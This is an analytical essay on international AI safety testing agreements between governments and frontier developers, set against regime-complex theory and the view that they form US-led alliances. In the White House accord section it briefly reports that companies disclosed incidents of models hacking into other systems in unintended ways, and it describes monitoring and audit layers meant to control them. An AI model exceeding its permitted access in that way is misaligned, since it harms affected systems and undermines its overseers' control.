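Australia's agreement with Anthropic is the only one whose preparation is partly public. Officials wrote a briefing for the ministers who were to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the day of the signing, 1 April 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources later released the briefing, with deletions, under freedom of information law.

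Under the heading "What we want", the officials listed investment by Anthropic in line with the national interest, recognition of the signing, and attention to AI's effects on the economy and society. Under "What they want", they wrote that Amodei wished to discuss his views on AI and opportunities to invest in Australia, and they blacked out another item. This second list is the officials' guess or summary of Anthropic's wishes, so it is weaker evidence about the company than about the government. Safety testing does not appear in the visible part of either list, although the suggested talking points mention safety, investment and research.

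Investment also shaped the memorandum. According to the briefing, the prospect of cheap renewable energy for data centres attracted Anthropic to Australia, and the company had so far built its own data centres only in the United States. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), the company agrees to follow the government's expectations of data centre developers. The government had published those expectations nine days earlier, after consulting Anthropic about them.

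The officials described the memorandum as a kind of "head agreement", a general text under which the parties may negotiate detailed ones, for instance on AI safety. The public text may contain little about testing because the parties expected to deal with it elsewhere.

### Access to models before release

Only the American agreements clearly provide for access to models before release. The British memorandum with Google DeepMind comes closest by giving the UK institute "priority technical access to its frontier models", which could mean access before the public or only preferential access after launch. The British memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere do not mention access for the institute. None of the agreements between governments provides for such access either. The only joint test mentioned in the US–UK summary was to be on a model the public could already use.

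Anthropic announced that it would take part in joint safety and security evaluations with the Australian institute. But the memorandum it signed in Canberra refers only to "technical exchanges and collaborations", which could include joint evaluations or mean a few meetings a year.

The UK institute also saw Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, although nothing in the public memorandum entitled it to. When Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September 2026, British officials had no published clause to cite.

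Unpublished documents may contain firmer terms. The British memoranda leave any binding agreements between the parties untouched, so a separate contract could cover access. In Australia, a senior official circulated an updated draft of the memorandum and a confidentiality deed a day after a meeting with Anthropic. The released papers don't show what was in the deed or whether anyone signed it. Even if private contracts contain stricter rules than the memoranda suggest, other governments can't form expectations around rules they haven't read.

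### Passing information to others

Suppose the UK institute finds that an Anthropic model is unusually good at hacking into power stations and wants to warn its Australian counterpart. Britain and Australia have agreed to exchange this kind of information, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*. But the British memorandum with Anthropic has no clause on whether the institute may pass on what it learns.

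According to the US–UK summary, the two institutes intend to share information across all their work, but only in line with national laws, regulations "and contracts". A developer that lets one institute test its model could use a contract to stop the results from reaching the other. If such contracts are common, governments can share only as much information as the companies allow.

The agreement between Australia and Canada covers confidentiality in more detail. Each government must treat the other's material as confidential, subject to its own laws. A government that intends to disclose the other's material should try to give reasonable notice, and should tell the recipient that the material is confidential. The duty does not cover information that is already public or that a government obtained independently. The agreement excludes classified material, for which the two countries have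 Five Eyes channels.

The American announcements differ on foreign partners. In 2024 NIST said the US institute planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration" with the UK institute. The May 2026 announcement describes cooperation among American agencies and mentions no foreign institute. Sharing may have continued despite the omission, but the only public sign of a British role in the American company agreements comes from the version that officials have since replaced.

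### Legal force, disputes and exit

None of the published memoranda is binding. Three of the British ones end with almost the same two sentences, which make the text "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements" and keep it separate from government purchasing decisions. The Google DeepMind version adds that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in any future competition for contracts. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic has no legal effect and promises no preference in purchasing, grants or regulation. The purchasing clauses are there because the companies also want to sell to the governments that test them.

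The American memoranda of 2024 were non-binding too, as Jackson reported. The US institute describes its agreements with developers in general as voluntary.

Australia and Canada are the only parties whose public text contains a procedure for disputes. They must settle any disagreement by talking to each other and may not take it to a court, a tribunal or any other third party. This deliberately puts the procedure at the bottom of the scale of delegation that Abbott, Keohane and colleagues devised. A government that objects to the other's conduct can still expect a conversation about it.

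The same text has the only exit clause. Either country can end the arrangement with six months' notice, and the two must then discuss any unfinished work. A notice period matters even in a non-binding text because both sides know what to expect if one withdraws. The British memorandum with Google DeepMind runs for 36 months, to December 2028, but has no rule on early withdrawal. The other British memoranda and the Australian one with Anthropic have neither an end date nor an exit clause, so they do not prevent a party from leaving without notice.

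Officials signed the Australia–Canada memorandum, whereas ministers and chief executives signed Britain's agreements with Anthropic and Google DeepMind and Australia's with Anthropic. This may help explain why the memorandum is more detailed, since officials who have to run a programme need to know who pays and what stays confidential, while ministers can announce a partnership with a list of shared ambitions.

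### The terms side by side

The tables set out the terms of each agreement. For agreements marked "unpublished", no text appears to be public, so the entries come from official announcements or press reports.

| Agreement | Text | Stated aim | What the parties will do | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK, April 2024 | Unpublished; official summary | Shared approach to AI safety research and testing | One joint test, research, information sharing, possible staff exchanges | None in the summary |
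| UK–Canada, May 2024, renewed October 2026 | 2024 statement; 2026 announcement only | Safety science, then AI security | Standards, information sharing, possible joint evaluations | None mentioned |
| Australia–Canada, March 2026 | Full | Framework for technical cooperation | Workplan in 180 days; optional joint research and exchanges | None |
| Australia–UK, May 2026 | Unpublished; official overview | Better measurement of AI risks and response to them | Information sharing and joint research | None in the overview |
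| US–OpenAI and US–Anthropic, August 2024, later renegotiated | Unpublished | Safety research and testing, revised to suit new directives | Company gives access; institute tests and gives feedback | Yes |
| US–Google DeepMind, US–Microsoft and US–xAI, May 2026 | Unpublished | Assessment of frontier abilities and national security risks | Company gives access; government tests, partly in classified settings | Yes |
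| UK–Anthropic, February 2025 | Full | Opportunities from advanced AI | Public services, security research, economic data | None |
| UK–Cohere, June 2025 | Full | Stronger British AI abilities | Public services, fellowships, defence, possible security research | None for the institute |
| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | Full | Economic growth through AI | Adoption, infrastructure, possible information sharing | None |
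| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Full | AI opportunities and preparedness | Public services, science, joint security research | "Priority" access, timing unstated |
| Australia–Anthropic, April 2026 | Full | Goals of Australia's National AI Plan | Technical exchanges, economic data, data centre standards | None |

| Agreement | Sharing with third parties | Legal force | Disputes | Duration and exit |
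|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK | Not in the summary; sharing between the two is subject to laws and contracts | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
| UK–Canada | Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Australia–Canada | Confidential; notice before disclosure | Non-binding | Consultation only | Open-ended; six months' notice |
| Australia–UK | Not in the overview | Not in the overview | Not in the overview | Not in the overview |
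| US–OpenAI and US–Anthropic | UK institute helps with feedback (2024 version) | Non-binding (2024 version) | Unknown | Unknown |
| US–Google DeepMind, US–Microsoft and US–xAI | Across US agencies | Voluntary | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK–Anthropic, UK–Cohere and UK–OpenAI | Not mentioned | Non-binding | No clause | No clause |
| UK–Google DeepMind | Rules on personal data only | Non-binding | No clause | 36 months; no exit clause |
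| Australia–Anthropic | Not mentioned | No legal effect | No clause | No clause |

### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of six companies used a different form on 29 September 2026, a single text called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia all signed it. The text fills about a page, with the signatures on another.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. The controls should also stop models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic,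 Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed roughly similar incidents.

The accord is closer to a set of general rules than anything in the bilateral agreements, because the same duties apply to every signatory. But it doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so six companies could each pass a different audit. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and those meetings may fill some of the gaps.

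The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text allows that its measures might later become law.

The accord's signatories are not the same as the companies with testing agreements. Microsoft has a testing agreement with the US institute, but its chief executive attended the meeting without signing the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed but are not among the five companies in NIST's announcements. The accord shows that fierce competitors could agree on a common text, but it involves only one government and companies based in that government's country.

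### Counting the links

Linking every pair among n parties takes n(n−1)/2 bilateral agreements, so ten governments would need 45. If one government acts as a hub, nine agreements are enough to connect it to all the rest. Adding five companies creates another 50 possible pairs, because each of the ten governments can sign with each company.

Ten is a realistic number of countries. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists ten, besides the European Union, whose leaders endorsed such cooperation: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. For the companies, the natural choice is the five American developers that have testing agreements with the US government.

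At least four of the 45 government pairs (about 9 per cent) have an agreement on AI safety. At least 12 of the 50 government-company pairs (24 per cent) have one, including Anthropic's pairings with Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each pair counts once, even if it has signed more than one text. These figures are minimums because a government may announce an agreement only in its own language, or not at all.

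| Government | Agreements with other governments | Agreements with the five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3 (Australia, Canada, United States) | 3 (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI) |
| United States | 1 (Britain) | 5 (all) |
| Australia | 2 (Britain, Canada) | 1 (Anthropic) |
| Canada | 2 (Australia, Britain) | None found |
| Japan, South Korea, Singapore | None found | 1 each (Anthropic) |
| France, Germany, Italy | None found | None found |

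Britain is party to three of the four agreements between governments, but these cover only three of the nine other governments. Its partners are Canada, Australia and the United States. The fourth agreement is between Canada and Australia, so the United States has an agreement only with Britain.

Britain also has memoranda with companies outside the five, including Cohere, the chipmaker Nvidia and ElevenLabs. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025) covers AI in telecommunications, and its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026) covers public services and the creative economy. Canada has a memorandum with Cohere on the use of AI in government, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025).

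Among the companies, Anthropic has the most agreements, with six of the ten governments. OpenAI and Google have two each, and Microsoft and xAI have one each. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have no bilateral agreements in the count except those with Anthropic. Several of these governments are therefore linked bilaterally only through a company, whereas states in this field normally deal with one another directly.

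Counting the agreements equally ignores large differences between them. Britain's memorandum with Nvidia concerns better mobile networks, while the American agreements let officials test unreleased models in classified settings. Britain has the most agreements, but only the United States has early-access agreements with all five developers. Those who see the agreements as American-led alliances give more weight to that access than to the number of agreements Britain has signed.

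### Common clauses, references and rights

Some clauses recur often enough to suggest copying or a shared template. Nearly all the agreements between governments provide for sharing information on frontier models, comparing ways to test them and doing joint research. Three of the four also include staff exchanges and common standards. In agreements between governments and companies, the most common clause is a statement that the text isn't binding.

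Anthropic's memoranda with Britain and Australia are similar in substance. Both cover collaboration with the national safety institute, data from the company's Economic Index (which tracks how people use Claude), supply chains, and support for start-ups. Australian officials may have borrowed from the British text, or Anthropic may have made the same proposals to both governments.

Other provisions are specific to one government and one company. The Australian memorandum applies the Economic Index to mining, farming, health care and finance, and has a clause on renewable energy. The British agreement with Cohere covers defence, and the one with Google DeepMind mentions data for fusion research. According to the Australian briefing, officials had tailored the areas of collaboration to "Anthropic's strengths". Tailoring makes sense if a government wants to get the most out of a particular company,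 but it works against general rules in Ruggie's sense. The clauses most relevant to a regime, on access and on what happens to the results, are also the ones that differ most between agreements or are missing.

Several agreements refer to arrangements beyond their two parties. The United States and Britain committed to making similar agreements with other countries. The 2024 partnership between Britain and Canada builds on the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risks from the 2023 summit, and Australia and Britain promised to support the network of institutes. The most unusual reference is in Google DeepMind's memorandum, which commits the company to the goals of the US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal, an agreement between two governments. These references are weak signs of what Keohane called nesting. They express support for a wider project but don't restrict what the parties can agree,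 whereas GATT's rules limited the agreements its members could make in pairs.

No published agreement gives a right to a third party. Google DeepMind's memorandum with the British government comes closest, with a promise that the company will gain no advantage in bidding for government contracts. That protects its competitors, but they couldn't enforce it, because the memorandum isn't binding. The agreements also have no equivalent of a most-favoured-nation clause, which would require a developer to offer every partner institute the best terms it gives to any of them. If Anthropic gave a new model to Britain a month before release and to Australia on the day of the launch, Australia could complain, but the company would not have broken either country's memorandum.

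## The view that a regime already exists

None of the published agreements gives rights to anyone outside the pair that signed it. Someone who believes that a regime already exists can accept this, because they find the common rules in the general promises that many governments and companies have made together. On this view, the bilateral agreements are how particular pairs carry out those promises. Similarly, the fact that each owner signs a separate contract with a builder doesn't mean that a city has no building code setting the load a balcony must bear.

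### Regime complexes

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the idea of a *regime complex* in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). They meant a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject, none of which ranks above the rest. They studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes. A company that breeds a new wheat from a Mexican variety may have to consider the convention on biodiversity, the World Trade Organization's rules on patents and a UN treaty on crop genes, which are not fully consistent with one another. Governments that disliked the rules in one forum tried to get better ones in another.

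*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) places international arrangements on a scale from a single regime with one comprehensive set of rules to a scatter of institutions with no core and few or no links. A regime complex lies in between, because its parts are separate regimes that are linked but have no overall design. Keohane and Victor doubted that governments with such different interests would agree on one strong climate treaty. They also saw advantages in a complex, since countries can proceed at different speeds and change one part without renegotiating the whole.

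The climate complex includes the UN climate convention, the Montreal Protocol (many chemicals that damage the ozone layer also warm the planet), the development banks and smaller clubs such as the G20. Keohane and Victor's map of it also includes bilateral initiatives. In 2010, for example, Norway promised Indonesia up to $1 billion to reduce deforestation. The two governments meant their deal to fit a UN scheme on forest emissions that many more governments were still negotiating.

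### Scholars who apply the idea to AI

In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) describe the emerging rules for AI as a regime complex. They note that AI has no central institution like the World Trade Organization in trade. A Council of Europe inventory they cite lists 166 AI initiatives launched by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, and 154 launched by national authorities. Their claim requires only that initiatives overlap with nobody in charge, and it leaves open whether the initiatives achieve anything.

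Klein and Patrick (2024) go further and recommend a regime complex in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They argue that AI needs work on several fronts at once, that different tasks suit different groups of countries, and that non-binding declarations can make progress where a treaty would take too long. They also acknowledge that when nobody is in charge, efforts can duplicate one another or leave gaps, and a government that dislikes one forum can set up a rival. But they mostly describe a complex that they expect to emerge and want policymakers to shape, so their paper is weaker support for the claim that a regime exists now.

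In *Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024), Huw Roberts and three colleagues argue that a weak regime complex already exists. They attribute its weakness to competition between states, dysfunctional international institutions, and disagreement over priorities. They think governments would do better to strengthen existing arrangements than to attempt an ambitious new institution.

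None of these scholars based their case on bilateral agreements. Klein and Patrick define a regime complex as a collage of "overlapping multilateral arrangements", and Tallberg and colleagues draw their examples from bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and the European Union. This is partly because of timing, as the Carnegie paper appeared eleven days before the United States and Britain signed the first of the agreements between institutes. Counting the agreements as parts of the complex therefore extends these scholars' work, although the climate map offers a precedent.

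### The network of safety institutes

The body closest to the agreements is a network of the institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which met in San Francisco in November 2024. First called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes did from theirs.

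The network lets members work together without a separate agreement for every pair. Kenya, for example, can work on tests with Britain and Japan without signing a bilateral agreement with either.

Members have run three joint tests. The first, in 2024, was a pilot meant largely to find out how institutes in different countries could run the same test. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it, using Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the model's general knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to make up facts that weren't in a document it was given.

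The second exercise covered two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The testers made harmful requests about topics such as violent crime and privacy, and checked whether the models refused. The safeguards varied in strength with the language and the kind of harm. The testers also found that an AI system used to judge the answers was not equally reliable across languages, so they still needed people to read them. An institute that tests only in English could easily miss both problems.

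In 2025 the members turned to testing AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. They studied leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, but said they cared more about how to run such tests than about the scores. The report on the exercise lists participants from nine members, but none from the United States.

A single joint evaluation would fail the test of shared procedures, but the members have run three exercises. They are developing a common method and revise it when it works badly. However, no rule requires one institute to accept another's results. If Singapore's institute clears a model, Canada's is free to test it again or ignore the finding.

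The network and the bilateral agreements could also complement each other. The network's first two exercises used open-weight models. Testing an unreleased model requires access, which the network can't grant but a government can obtain from a company. For example, the British institute could use a bilateral agreement to test an unreleased Claude model with a shared method that Kenyan and Singaporean testers helped improve. This is probably the best argument for treating the agreements as working parts of something larger, though outsiders can't easily tell how often such testing happens.

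### The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, at the end of its Hiroshima process. The code lists eleven actions for developers, including testing their models before and after release, reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do, sharing information about incidents and protecting their systems from theft. It applies to organisations in any country.

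Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting system for the code. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The procedure is modest, but it lets outsiders compare what two companies claim about the same subject.

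In November 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, described the Hiroshima process as a common foundation for governing AI internationally, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). Japan launched the process, so her government has an interest in saying so. Still, a head of government was appealing to it three years later as something other countries should use, as one would expect if it had become part of a regime.

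The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are more specific. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* lists the sixteen original signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates also signed.

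Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it measures severe risks and which it would consider intolerable. It also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep risks below the intolerable level. Whether or not companies have kept these promises, the commitments as written are the best example of general rules in the field, because the same duties apply to a developer in Beijing and one in San Francisco.

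The weak point is that each company sets its own thresholds. One may regard some help with a biological weapon as intolerable, while another objects only to a complete recipe, and both can truthfully say that they follow the commitments. Under the commitments, companies should take advice on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". They should also consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by home governments. For the leading developers, the home government is the American one. A company that let the American government test a model but refused the British government would arguably have kept its word.

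### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, many by video. Some signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text.

The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect material such as testing tools in a public repository. Developers will disclose the known risks of their models and keep the means to shut them down, including during training. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential ways to report dangers. All the signatories support faster warnings about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism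 for cooperation would help.

Official copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's copy, last changed the following morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Global News also counted Japan among the supporters.

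Japan did not sign. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the government should not prejudge any specific approach at this stage, according to ASCII.jp and El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that leaders of all three extra states attended the meeting, so the Dutch officials may have copied a list of participants. Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) says the prime minister joined the call but does not say he signed anything. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which drew on the French presidency's account, also named the six states on the Canadian list. Six is therefore the best-supported number of signatories on the day. Britain or Sierra Leone may have joined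 afterwards, since the declaration is open to new signatories.

The Canadian list also has ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere, and four civil society groups, including LawZero, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio leads. The Dutch list has nine companies and no civil society groups. An arrangement that depends on shared expectations should have one text, but the Dutch copy includes "verification" among the matters on which the signatories want quick results, and the Canadian copy doesn't. This is a large difference, because verification means checking that others keep their promises.

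BetaKit noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken part in the talks. Neither list includes xAI. Three of the five American developers that have testing agreements with the US government signed. Only Canada and France, of the ten founders of the institutes' network, are certain to have signed.

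A month later, King Charles III launched a set of ten principles at Buckingham Palace. They grew out of a meeting he held in September at Dumfries House in Scotland and later private discussions organised by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. The Dumfries House Principles require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes another principle, that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

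IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explained that the organisers did not intend to prescribe a system of regulation. In Krasner's terms, the text has principles and some norms but no rules or procedures. It helps the case for a regime because executives from Google DeepMind and Nvidia attended the launch, and neither Google nor Nvidia is on the Paris lists. But attending a reception is much weaker evidence than signing a declaration.

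### What the bilateral agreements cite and carry out

The common texts often refer to one another. The Paris Call mentions the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the institutes' network by name. It also cites the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders used that statement to ask developers to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to coordinate their standards.

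Some of the bilateral agreements also refer to this wider project. In 2024 Britain and Canada described their partnership as part of a growing network of institutes, according to the *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED. When they renewed the partnership in October 2026, they cited the Canadian prime minister's signing of the Call for Control in support of their joint work, according to the announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). Britain was not among the Call's first signatories.

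Britain and Norway reached a new understanding on 12 November 2026, three days after the Paris meeting. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, they plan to share good practice on testing between the British institute and AI Norway. They also want to use their joint work to strengthen cooperation in multilateral forums and on international standards. Canada and France had also linked bilateral and multilateral work in ISED's *Canada* (2024), when they agreed to coordinate before Canada led the G7 and France hosted an AI summit. Their agreement was a political declaration about responsible AI and did not set up testing.

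An agreement can also carry out a common promise without mentioning it. When an American developer lets the US government test a model, it does what the Seoul commitments recommend on outside evaluation. But the developer might have done so anyway. Citations of the promise are better evidence of a connection, and they appear mostly in agreements between governments.

| Common text or body | Who takes part | Main promise or activity | Connection with bilateral agreements |
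|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | G7 governments as authors; developers that choose to report | Test models, manage risks and report on them | Overlaps with agreements on testing |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish thresholds; stop if risks remain too high | American testing agreements provide an outside evaluation |
| Institutes' network, 2024 | Ten founding members | Develop common methods for testing | UK–Canada and Australia–UK refer to it |
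| Call for Control, 2026 | 22 leaders at first | Mandatory testing, common standards, shared incident reports | The renewed UK–Canada partnership refers to it |
| Paris Call, 2026 | At least six states and nine companies | Common evaluation framework and faster warnings | Preserves existing arrangements for testing |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | AI executives and other invited leaders | Human control and shared responsibility | No direct connection |

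In the Paris Call, developers promise to support independent evaluation "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The Call does not name the bilateral agreements, but these are the main existing arrangements under which governments test unreleased models. If the phrase refers to them, the signatories made a general promise and left the parties to each bilateral agreement to decide how to keep it. A less generous reading is that the developers may also have wanted to avoid any new obligation.

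### Companies as members of a regime

A frontier AI regime would be odd if it left out the companies that build the technology, and Krasner's definition of a regime can include them because it refers to "actors" rather than only to states.

*The Governance Triangle* (2009), by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, helps to describe what the companies do. Abbott and Snidal studied schemes that regulate business across borders. They placed each scheme in a triangle, with states, firms and non-governmental organisations at the corners, according to how large a part each kind of actor has in running it. They argued that a good scheme needs independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to operate, and that one kind of actor rarely has all four.

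AI testing fits this well. Anthropic knows more about Claude than any official does, but it is a poor judge of whether its own product is safe enough to sell. A government is more independent but has less expertise. The bilateral testing agreements are on the side of the triangle between states and firms. The Paris Call is nearer the middle because civil society groups signed it too.

Jessica Green distinguishes two kinds of private authority in *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014). With *delegated* authority, states hand a task to private actors. The UN climate system relied on private auditors to check projects that earned carbon credits. With *entrepreneurial* authority, private actors write a rule that others adopt without a government ordering them to. A research institute and a business association wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, and companies around the world now use it to count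 their emissions.

The Seoul commitments look like the entrepreneurial kind. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published its own version that December, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to write similar frameworks. The rule began inside the industry, and governments then asked more companies to follow it. Companies therefore wrote some of the rules as well as accepting them, which is a reason to count them as members in their own right.

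The opposing view is that only states can have obligations in an international order. Lawyers who hold it can point to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company case of 1952. After Iran nationalised the company's oil operations, Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice, arguing that the company's contract with Iran was also a kind of treaty between the two governments. The court ruled that it was an ordinary contract between a government and a foreign company, and that Britain was not a party to it. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's memorandum with Australia creates no obligation between Australia and the United States.

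This argument is strong as a claim about law but weaker as a claim about regimes. The published agreements between governments aren't legally binding either, so legal force can't distinguish the states from the companies here. If a regime consists of convergent expectations, a developer whose conduct everyone else relies on is as much a member as a government ministry.

The argument still has practical force. Washington's interventions of June and September 2026 showed that a company can keep its promises to a foreign government only as far as its home government permits. A regime that included the American developers without the American government would be fragile, and Washington's absence from the Paris Call is a bigger gap than a count of signatures suggests.

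### Whether the term is too broad

A critic might say that "regime complex" could describe any crowded field. Almost every international subject has several organisations, some declarations and a few private codes. If those are enough, saying that AI has a regime complex means only that many people have met to discuss it.

Keohane and Victor's scale provides a partial answer because it also allows for cases where no regime exists. It classes institutions with no links among them as a fragmented collection. For example, thousands of European towns have twinning agreements, often with similar wording and purposes, but if Coventry ended its agreement with Dresden, there would be no noticeable effect on Lyon or Birmingham. Klein and Patrick cite cyberspace as a warning, since discord among the major powers left its governance extremely fragmented.

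In AI, a change in one part of the system sometimes affects the others. If the network improved a test for harmful answers in Telugu, every member institute could use the better version in its own work with developers. The agreements between Britain and its partners would lose a common reference, and probably some shared methods, if the network disappeared.

The American agreements with developers have weaker links and, on the public evidence, would work much as they do now if the network and the Paris Call disappeared. Washington has also resisted new links. France proposed a high-level G7 group to test advanced models and share reports of incidents, but the United States would not join the other six members in a statement, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). An American official objected that the plan was vague and might create unnecessary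 bureaucracy. The idea of a complex therefore fits Britain, Canada and their partners fairly well, but it is least accurate for the American agreements, which provide the most important access.

Keohane and Victor also proposed six qualities for judging a regime complex. They were writing about climate change, so the right-hand column of the table extends their questions to AI.

| Quality | Question | The AI arrangements |
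|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Do the parts support one another? | Partly: the texts overlap and cite one another, but the United States rejected the G7 group |
| Accountability | Can outsiders find out what the bodies do and demand an explanation? | Low: the OECD publishes companies' reports, but important agreements remain secret |
| Determinacy | Is it clear what the rules require? | Low: companies choose their own thresholds |
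| Sustainability | Can the arrangements withstand political shocks? | Uncertain: testing has continued under two American presidents |
| Epistemic quality | Do the rules reflect the best available knowledge? | Fairly good: institutes test their methods together and revise them |
| Fairness | Do benefits and burdens fall fairly? | Mixed: Kenya belongs to the network, but few governments get early access |

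Low marks support the judgement of Roberts and his colleagues that this complex is weak, but they would not disprove its existence.

The word "regime" raises a further difficulty. In Keohane and Victor's account, a complex consists of regimes, so at least one part has to qualify as a regime by itself. A group of overlapping institutions could fit Tallberg and colleagues' description without containing a single regime in Krasner's sense.

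The best candidate for an existing regime is the testing of frontier models for dangerous abilities. The principle is that developers can't fully predict what a model will do, so somebody should look for dangers before they cause harm. The norm is that developers should let outsiders check their models. The Seoul commitments contain rules about thresholds, and the network's methods and the OECD's questions are procedures. All four of Krasner's elements are in writing, so the arrangement belongs at least in the bottom row of Levy and colleagues' table, among the classic and dead-letter regimes.

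Whether the agreements amount to a regime depends on whether expectations converge, and politicians' statements offer some evidence of that. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement that developers should report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. He also asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them his institute's help, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He hopes to secure the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, at a G20 summit in November 2027.

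Much of what Burnham asked for is already in the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments or the Paris Call. If he had believed that companies and governments already owed one another these things, he could have told them to keep their promises. Governments in a working regime also ask for more, as the ozone negotiators did when they tightened their timetable, but those negotiators started from rules that the members recognised as their own. Burnham spoke as though the basic rules on AI had yet to be agreed.

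## The view that the agreements are alliances led by the United States

Many governments have already chosen partners in the competition over who controls AI, although Burnham spoke as if they had yet to agree on basic rules for it. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting the supply chains for AI, which run from mines and chip factories to ports and data centres. Anthropic's six government partners (the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore) all signed. People who see the AI agreements as American-led alliances doubt this is a coincidence. The United States controls most of the strongest models and the chips that run them. In their view, it shares both with friendly countries, keeps both from China, and treats testing as part of the same policy.

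### Why a leading state might prefer separate deals

After the Second World War, the United States joined its European allies in a single treaty, NATO, but formed most of its Asian alliances with one country at a time. Between 1951 and 1954 it signed separate security treaties with the Philippines, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These four made no promises to one another. Scholars call this pattern *hub and spoke* because one party has agreements with many others, which have few agreements among themselves.

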